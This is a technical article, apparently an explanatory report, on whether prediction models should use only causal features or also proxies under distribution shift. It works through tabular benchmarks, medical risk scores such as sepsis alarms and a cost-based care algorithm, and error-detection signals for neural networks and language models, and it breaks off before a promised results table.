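If the first two premises hold, the only error of a model that has learned the mechanism, in any setting, comes from the randomness of the outcome. Suppose a linear model also gives a weight b to a feature that isn't a cause. Shifting that feature by s adds b²s² to the average squared error. Under the third premise, s can be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case error is unbounded unless b is zero. The causal model therefore has the smallest worst-case error.

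This conclusion doesn't establish what happens in typical cases. In Zuo and Wang's model, the proxy was worth keeping until the variance of its extra noise exceeded 2. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

The second premise fails when a cause is hidden. The best forecast from the observed causes depends on how common the hidden cause is, as does the failure rate at a given input. If the hidden cause becomes more or less common, the forecast will be wrong, even though every feature in the model is a cause.

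In the earlier heart disease example, the forecast from obesity alone is 8 percent, which is 12 points below the true rate of 20 percent in the rehabilitation centre. If the forecast also uses yellow fingers, which again occur in 80 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers, it becomes 15 percent for patients who have them and 5.8 percent for the others. The average forecast at the centre is then 13.2 percent, which is 6.8 points too low. Including yellow fingers therefore removes almost half of the error, even though they do not cause heart disease.

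### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set came with several domains, such as groups of people or places, so they could train models in some domains and test them in others. They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

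- *Causal*: the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, these include education and former smoking.
- *Arguably causal*: all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome or that may both affect it and be affected by it. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- *Anti-causal*: the outcome affects the feature. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, heart disease and strokes.

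In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within error bars. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and models with only the causal features came last. Between domains, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more than the full models' in seven tasks and less in only one, where the causal model always predicted the most common outcome. Five tasks had anti-causal features, and adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five. But in two of them, models with only anti-causal features did extremely badly in new domains.

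Nastl and Hardt checked whether they had put features in the wrong group. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

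The comparison puts causal features at a disadvantage, because the strict definition left few of them. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Reddy and colleagues reused the same grouping in 2025 on some of these tasks. The table gives average accuracy in new domains, in percent. XGBoost (a large set of decision trees) and the neural network use ordinary training, while the other three methods are designed to perform steadily across domains.

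| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The arguably causal features accounted for most of the gain. Adding the rest made little difference and lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. Reddy and colleagues averaged over random settings of each method in this comparison, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs. Still, the case is stronger for keeping features that might be causes than for keeping those that clearly aren't.

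### Hidden causes as the explanation

Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using all the features works: if the domains differ only in how much weight each kind of case has, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. This holds if the weights depend only on the observed features, as in covariate shift. If the weights depend on a hidden cause, the best prediction for a given input can change.

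Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to shifts in a hidden cause, which can change the relation between observed causes and the outcome. Features that carry information about the hidden cause then help prediction, whether or not they are causes themselves.

The relation between a feature and the outcome can even reverse. Suppose that Y = X − 2U, and that X equals U plus a little noise. In a city where U is constant, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. Across cities with very different values of U, X and U rise together, so a line fitted to the pooled data falls by about 1 for each unit of X. Reddy and colleagues simulated such a reversal, and methods designed to find stable relations got the direction wrong, as did ordinary regression. Adding summary statistics for each environment to the regression, such as the average of X, recovered the correct direction. Adding a proxy for U as well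 improved the predictions further. In another simulation, where the proxies depended only on U, the error fell as the number of proxies grew.

The evidence from real data is less direct. For eight of the tasks, Reddy and colleagues measured how much the domain, E, reveals about the features and the outcome. They found that P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all differed between domains, as they would if a hidden cause had shifted. On seven data sets, however, their estimate for the last of these, I(Y; E | X), is about 2, and a yes-or-no outcome cannot carry more than 1 bit of information. The chain rule for mutual information gives the same quantity from their other three estimates:

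I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For hospital readmission, the corrected value is 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078, compared with the reported 2.032. The corrected values for the eight data sets range from 0.02 to 0.42. They are all above zero, so P(Y | X) probably differs between domains, but by much less than reported.

A change in the mechanism would also produce such differences, so they don't prove that a hidden cause is responsible. For example, American states have different rules on who can receive food stamps, so identical households can get different decisions.

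Reddy and colleagues also argue that a model should learn relations specific to each environment. They split the information that a prediction Ŷ carries about the outcome into two terms:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

The first is the information the features carry about the outcome within an environment, and the second is the part of it that the prediction does not use. But because Ŷ depends only on X, this equation holds only if I(X; Y | E) equals I(X; Y), which a hidden common cause does not guarantee. If X almost determines Y, and Y is more common in some environments than in others, I(X; Y) is larger than I(X; Y | E). We can still safely claim that a proxy increases I(X; Y | E) if it adds information about the outcome within each environment. Whether it also improves predictions in a new environment depends on whether its link to the hidden cause holds there.

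### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that ordinary training succeeds on many benchmarks because they contain no shift that makes relying on the spurious correlation hurt accuracy. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If the shift did make the correlation harmful, models that exploit spurious features more should gain on familiar data and lose on shifted data. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited show the pattern.

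Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a study of chest X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on such images but can miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't yet been treated.

A benchmark's average can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of related examples on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search tends to find some groups by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for groups this large whose members have something in common. Models that do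 better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, and when they don't, spurious correlations are not necessarily the cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to break this pattern.

When a correlation does reverse, models that use only causal features are much more accurate. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determined the class, and colour agreed with it in up to 98 percent of training cases. When the test data reversed the correlation with colour, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14 percent, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85 percent. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that models trained in the ordinary way performed worse than chance when an extreme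 artificial correlation flipped. Methods designed to generalise to new domains did better in such cases, but still far worse than a model that ignored the spurious feature. They had no significant advantage over ordinary training when the correlation was less extreme.

Even benchmarks built to test for spurious correlations rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods by their accuracy on the group where each did worst, and found that methods that scored higher on Waterbirds tended to score lower on NICO++, another image benchmark.

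Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism applies less directly to Nastl and Hardt, because the audit that Stanford HAI describes covered images and online comments rather than tabular data. A benchmark selected because a correlation breaks in it can show how badly a model fails when that happens, but not how often it happens in use. Nastl and Hardt's domains reflect real differences between places and people, so their results are better evidence about ordinary shifts, though they don't rule out a rare and severe one.

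### Attraction, adoption and failure

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows how both sides' results can arise from the same training process. The outcome Y is +1 or −1, equally often. So are the two features, a stable one, Z, and a shortcut, S. The correlation between Z and Y is γ in every setting, which means that Z equals Y with probability (1 + γ)/2. The correlation between S and Y is ρ, which varies. Given Y, the errors of Z and S are independent. The model predicts the sign of

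w_Z · Z + w_S · S

with weights chosen by logistic regression, including a penalty on large weights. Because both features are +1 or −1, the prediction follows whichever has the larger positive weight. The thresholds are:

| What happens | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training gives the shortcut some positive weight | ρ_train > 0 |
| The model adopts the shortcut | ρ_train > γ |
| The adopted shortcut does worse than the stable feature | ρ_test < γ |
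| The adopted shortcut does worse than chance | ρ_test < 0 |

If Z is perfect (γ = 1) and S is not, the model still learns to put some weight on the shortcut S, because S is usually right and using it makes the model more confident on average. But Z always keeps the larger weight, so the model makes no errors in any setting.

Errors become possible when Z is imperfect. Li compares the average training loss L of a model with that of the same model after swapping its two weights:

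L(w_Z, w_S) − L(w_S, w_Z) = ½ (ρ_train − γ)(w_Z − w_S)

If ρ_train is above γ, swapping the two weights would reduce the loss of any model that gives Z the larger weight, so training ends with the larger weight on S.

In Li's example, γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so in training Z is right 77.5 percent of the time and S is right 90 percent of the time. The model therefore relies on S. In a new setting with ρ_test = 0.70, the model is still more accurate than Z, at 85 percent. With ρ_test = −0.30, the same model is right only 35 percent of the time. We cannot tell from the training data which setting comes next.

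Nastl and Hardt's tasks resemble the case where ρ_test stays above γ, while Salaudeen and colleagues want benchmarks where ρ_test falls below γ. In Waterbirds, the background has ρ_train = 0.9 and ρ_test = 0. By Li's thresholds, a model would adopt the background if it could recognise fewer than 95 percent of the birds without it, and would then do no better than chance on the test set.

A hidden cause usually lowers γ, because the observed causes predict the outcome less well without it. The model is then more likely to rely on a shortcut, but the shortcut can also weaken further before it predicts the outcome less well than the stable feature does.

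In Li's model, both features are equally easy to learn, but real features often aren't. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a data set in which every odd number has a white patch, but a model trained on it doesn't use the patch, so the spurious feature does no harm.

An engineer can sometimes estimate ρ_test without labels. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that predictions from stable features can replace labels when a model relearns how to use unstable ones, provided that the two kinds are independent given the label. That condition holds in Li's model, so the average of Z · S equals γ · ρ_test. With γ = 0.55, an average of 0.385 in the new setting means ρ_test is 0.70 and the shortcut is worth keeping, while an average of −0.165 means ρ_test is −0.30. The estimate is wrong if Z and S also share a hidden cause that the label doesn't capture. Reddy and colleagues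 note that ordinary training remained competitive with this method on a real medical data set.

### When the outcome is the model's own failure

A feature that is spurious for predicting an outcome can still cause a model's failures. A chest tube doesn't cause a collapsed lung, but an X-ray model that relies on the tube to detect collapsed lungs misses untreated patients, who don't have a tube. A failure predictor should therefore keep the tube as a feature. Any feature the X-ray model uses may affect when it fails, so the failure predictor's features shouldn't be chosen by whether they cause the disease.

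If failures depend only on a hidden cause, a rule that keeps only causal features leaves the failure predictor with no features. In the original ambulance example, the agent could then no longer ask for help only at large vehicles, a policy that cut the total penalty from 10,000 to 2,160 when a failure was 50 times as bad as a request for help.

If no ambulances are large anymore, the agent makes 980 useless requests and avoids no failures. The total is then 10,980, about a tenth more than if it never asked. Compared with never asking, the flag saves 7,840 if the link holds and wastes 980 if it breaks in this way, so it is worth using unless the chance of such a break is above 89 percent. An outcome predictor's losses are not limited like this, because a reversed shortcut directly produces wrong answers. The failure predictor's losses are not limited either if the company relies on low forecasts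 to remove other safeguards, such as a safety driver.

The failure predictor also needs examples from settings where the first model's shortcuts stopped working. A Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 5 percent of training images. A failure predictor fitted to those images would predict about the same error rate on the test set, where the classifier misclassifies half the images.

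A small number of oracle checks in the new setting can help to decide which features to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study this choice for linear regression. In their example, one model predicts skin cancer only from its causes, and another adds a symptom that may or may not look the same in the new population. They prove that labelled cases from the new population can identify the best of k models if its average squared error is lower than the others' by at least the order of

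ln(k) / n

where n is the number of labelled cases, provided that there is enough data from the old population and the features haven't shifted too much. With smaller gaps, no method can choose reliably. For four models and a gap of 0.01, this means roughly 140 cases, up to a constant factor. Simply picking the model with the lowest measured error may take on the order of 14,000. Large shifts tend to widen the gaps, which is why Kostin and colleagues find causal knowledge most useful there. When the gap is too small to detect, choosing the wrong model adds little to the average error, although it may still matter for rare and severe failures.

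## Risk scores in medicine and public policy that relied on proxies

Hospitals and health agencies have long used forecasts that depend on proxies. In four well-documented cases, a forecast that looked accurate was unsafe or misleading, each time for a different reason:

| Forecast | Hidden cause | Proxy | What undermines the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Intensity of treatment | History of asthma | Doctors who act on the forecast change the treatment |
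| Hip fracture on an X-ray | What staff already suspected | Scanner and type of order | The link depends on one hospital's procedures |
| Doctor visits for flu | Number of infections | Google searches | People's search behaviour drifts |
| Need for extra care | State of health | Cost of care | The model predicts the wrong target |

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method, which learned simple rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well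 that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The records had 46 features for each patient, but none showed whether the patient received intensive care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25 percent without it, and that 95 percent receive it. Their death rate is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 25 = 6 percent, well below the 10.86 percent for all patients in the data. A hospital that relied on this low rate to predict risk might keep 95 percent of its asthma patients out of intensive care. Their death rate would then rise to 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 25 = 24 percent.

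The forecast is accurate only if nobody uses it to reduce treatment. Caruana (2022) says such a model needs repair before it guides treatment, but calls it good for health insurers. An insurer may only want to know how many patients will die under the usual care.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients received the same care. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

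There probably was more to find. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model to 14,199 patients from the project that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

A doctor can inspect a plot of each curve f_j. The model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate. It again assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed this. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the networks of the 1990s had probably also learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method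 had produced no rule about it.

Even a missing measurement can be a proxy. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement, which suggests that doctors skip the test for patients who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, the model could no longer use this proxy.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If the curve is deleted, the model treats asthma patients like others with the same remaining features, which still understates their risk without intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma feature could be worse, because the model might learn the same effect from related features such as wheezing. The right weight for asthma has to come from medical knowledge, because the data include few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

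### Accurate forecasts that do harm

If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because they were predicted to be low-risk, their deaths would at least have shown up as prediction errors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse situation, in which the forecast causes harm and its measured accuracy improves.

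In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

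Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and 70 percent of them survive six months, treated or not. Of the others, 50 percent survive with treatment and 30 percent without it. These figures are invented:

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
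| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

One patient in ten dies sooner because of the model, but the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would count this as a success.

A higher AUROC can also be a good sign. If the centre had previously treated nobody, and the treatment helped patients with a good forecast, their survival would rise and so would the AUROC. An auditor therefore needs to know how the AUROC changed, whether the predicted outcome is desirable and what the old policy was. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which combinations of these are harmful when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy was the same for everyone and the mix of patients stays constant.

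They also prove that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If a 50 percent forecast is right for a group under both the old policy and the new one, the new policy has not changed that group's outcomes. A forecast that leads doctors to prevent deaths should become less accurate.

Hospital alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are meant to prevent deaths. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of one such alarm, TREWS, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients were not randomly assigned to a quick response, so part of the difference may reflect which patients received one.

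### An X-ray model that recognised the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays and tested them on 5,970 others. About 3 percent of the images showed a fracture. From the images alone, the models predicted 20 variables better than chance, including the patient's age and sex and 14 facts about hospital procedure. The scanner's model was the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 1.00. The trained models predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as high priority (0.79) about as well as whether the hip was broken (0.78).

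Hospital-procedure variables, such as which scanner was used, are related to fractures. A patient whom staff suspect of having a broken hip may get an urgent order and go to a department with its own scanner. The hidden cause is what staff already knew or suspected, and the scanner is a proxy for it. Hospital-procedure variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, much better than the image did, and adding the image did not improve the predictions.

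To find out how much the image model depended on such traces, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fractures in the test set and paired them with fracture-free images from increasingly similar patients:

| Fracture-free images chosen | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| To match on age and sex | 0.76 |
| To match on all patient variables, including falls and pain | 0.67 |
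| To match on patient and hospital-procedure variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which includes chance. Balancing the traces between the two groups left almost no ability to detect fractures.

This is strong evidence about that model but weaker evidence about X-ray models in general. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and averaged the network's features over the whole image. A thin fracture line could easily get lost in this process, while the overall look of a scanner's images would survive. When they repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, but they had fewer variables to match on.

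A model that depends on the scanner can fail even if the patients and their bones don't change. This can happen if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts using one scanner for both emergency and routine patients. It can also happen at another hospital, where the same type of scanner might be in the outpatient clinic.

Even where the link holds, a doctor may count the same evidence twice. Suppose that a high-priority order multiplies the odds of a fracture by 5, and that the model's output reflects only the order. The right probability is about 13 percent, up from 3. A doctor who knows about the order and treats the model's output as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 25 and arrive at 44 percent. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines evidence this way. Adding the model's output to the patient data still raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84, but a single model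 with access to both reached 0.86.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used search data to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures after a delay of about two weeks, and Google hoped to produce estimates sooner. The volume of certain searches was a proxy for the number of infections, the hidden cause.

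To build Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for the best matches to 1,152 data points from the CDC. Any term that became popular every winter could match the flu data. The engineers removed some obvious coincidences by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, but the system still partly detected winter instead of flu. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

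Google revised the system that year, but larger errors followed. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the 2011–2012 season they were more than 50 percent too high, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure.

Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of Google Flu Trends' errors than the common explanation, which was that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu. News may have contributed in the winter of 2012–2013, but it does not account for two years of errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could lead one worried person to make several flu-related searches. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold,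 did rise and fall with the system's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms that the system used.

If this explanation is right, Google caused a link shift in its own data, in which the same number of infections began to produce more searches. Engineers improved the search engine to serve its users and advertisers, and nobody was trying to distort the flu forecast.

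The searches were still useful for predicting flu. For the period after the revision, the average absolute error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a simple projection from older CDC figures, and 0.232 for a model that combined the two and kept correcting itself for recent errors. These corrections were possible because the true figures arrived two weeks later and could be checked against the forecasts. By contrast, a hospital that sends a patient to intensive care never learns what would have happened otherwise. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stress that problems like those of Google Flu Trends are not inherent in forecasting from large online data sets.

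### Cost of care in place of need for care

In the first three cases, the proxy was an input. A proxy can also replace the outcome a model learns to predict, and the forecast can then be wrong from the first day, even without any shift in the data.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. This care was meant for patients with complex health needs, but need is hard to measure. The score instead used the previous year's insurance claims, and not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year.

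The score worked as a forecast of cost for both Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

The reason is that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and work, discrimination, and distrust of the health system may explain the gap.

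Suppose a health system spends $2,000 per condition on one group of patients and $1,500 on another. A correct cost forecast of $12,000 then means six conditions in the first group and eight in the second. More data or a better algorithm would make the cost forecast more precise, but the two-condition difference would remain.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the simulated share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

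They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. For the top 3 percent of patients according to each model, the results were:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

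The three models capture fairly similar amounts of cost and illness, but the proportion of Black patients almost doubles from the first to the last.

Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

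The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate their illness. But physical measurements support the main finding, since Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. The health systems assumed when they set up their programmes that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care, which is less certain.

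A failure predictor can have the same flaw. If a company trains it on complaints, it will predict complaints and underestimate failures among users who rarely complain.

### Sepsis alarms in use today

Epic Systems, a hospital software company, released a sepsis score in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. This input predicts sepsis well, but mainly because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the alarm may come too late to be useful. An outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, which *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also summarises, found an AUROC of 0.63. The score detected 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alarms were correct.

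Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For comparison, they set the alarm at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

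| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that led to sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. The old one had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and patients developed sepsis in 7 to 14 percent of the visits it flagged. The new version performed only slightly worse, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only forecasts made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or certain tests, so its forecasts did not just reflect the doctor's suspicion.

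But the same score means different things at different hospitals. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's cutoff of 37 would miss many more cases than Emory does. The score performed worse in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from large specialist hospitals. More of their patients develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than an infection they arrive with.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture test and antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated patients. An alarm can also prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alarm more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. The results also exclude 10 to 30 percent of sepsis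 cases, depending on the site, because those patients developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. All four health systems had adjusted the model beforehand, and the data come from the period right after its introduction, so the study doesn't show how the model performs without adjustment or after several years.

Measured performance also depends heavily on how the scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied the second version to 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. The first method tests whether the model can identify patients who develop sepsis at some point.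 The second is closer to testing whether a nurse who has just received an alarm needs to act now.

Some sepsis models have moved between hospitals more successfully. One is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital developed. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, Summa Health. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that Sepsis Watch performed strongly across different health systems but that such results remain uncommon. A model's success in its own hospital is poor evidence that it will work elsewhere. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* warns that a model may depend on patterns specific to its site, as the hip fracture model depended on the scanner.

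### A kidney score that transfers well

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation predicts whether a patient with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant, usually within two or five years. Its common version uses only age, sex, the amount of the protein albumin in the urine and an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The true filtration rate is a hidden cause, which doctors estimate from blood levels of substances that the kidneys remove, usually creatinine and sometimes cystatin C.

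*Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* tested the equation on 27,125 people in Stockholm, using data from 2011 to 2021. The AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.97 whether the researchers estimated kidney filtration from creatinine, cystatin C or both, and with either of two formulas. Because the two substances have different sources of error, this suggests that the forecasts did not depend on errors specific to one blood test.

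The equation probably transfers well because its proxies are closely tied to the disease. Failing kidneys leave more creatinine in the blood regardless of which scanner a hospital uses or which patients it sends to intensive care. The high AUROC also comes partly from the range of disease severity among the patients, since it is easy to rank someone with mild disease below someone whose kidneys have almost failed.

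Ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are seriously ill. *Planning of kidney replacement therapy in advanced CKD using the KFRE formula* followed 503 patients in Barcelona and Seville whose kidneys were already filtering very slowly. Of these, 248 started dialysis or received a transplant, and 94 died before doing either. The equation had an AUROC of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and slightly underestimated the risk.

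The kidney failure risk equation's probabilities transfer less reliably than its ranking, as with the medical image models that Godau and colleagues tested under changing disease frequencies. In British and Swedish data, *The kidney failure risk equation in people with CKD and multimorbidity* found that the equation underestimated risk in most comparisons, with 1.01 to 2.18 times as many cases of kidney failure as it predicted. At the upper end, a forecast of 10 percent would mean an actual risk of about 22 percent. A clinic could still use the equation to decide whom to see first, but it should check the probabilities against its own patients before using a fixed cutoff to decide when to prepare someone for dialysis.

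## Failure detectors for neural networks and language models

Most failure detectors for neural networks use signals that the network produces, such as the probability it assigns to its answer. Each signal is a proxy for error, and it works only if it differs between right and wrong answers. When a shortcut causes an error, the same feature can also make the network assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

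### Four signals of error

- *Confidence*: An image classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest one is its confidence. A language model gives a probability p_i to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. *Perplexity*, exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i) for N tokens, is high when the model found its own text improbable. A user can also ask the model how sure it is.
- *Agreement*: The user asks the same question several times. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.
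- *Distance from training data*: The detector compares the network's internal description of an input with its descriptions of training examples. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.
- *Probes*: A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether the answer is wrong. It learns from answers that somebody has marked as right or wrong.

Probes have access to the most information, but they don't always detect errors best. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with plain output confidence in seven language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Confidence detected errors better in every model above 410 million parameters, although a probe can predict an error before the model has written anything. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found probes useful mainly for the kind of task they were trained on.

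### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that vary from errors that a model repeats. They compared each model's most probable answer with 15 random samples, and counted an error as repeated if all 16 answers meant the same. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

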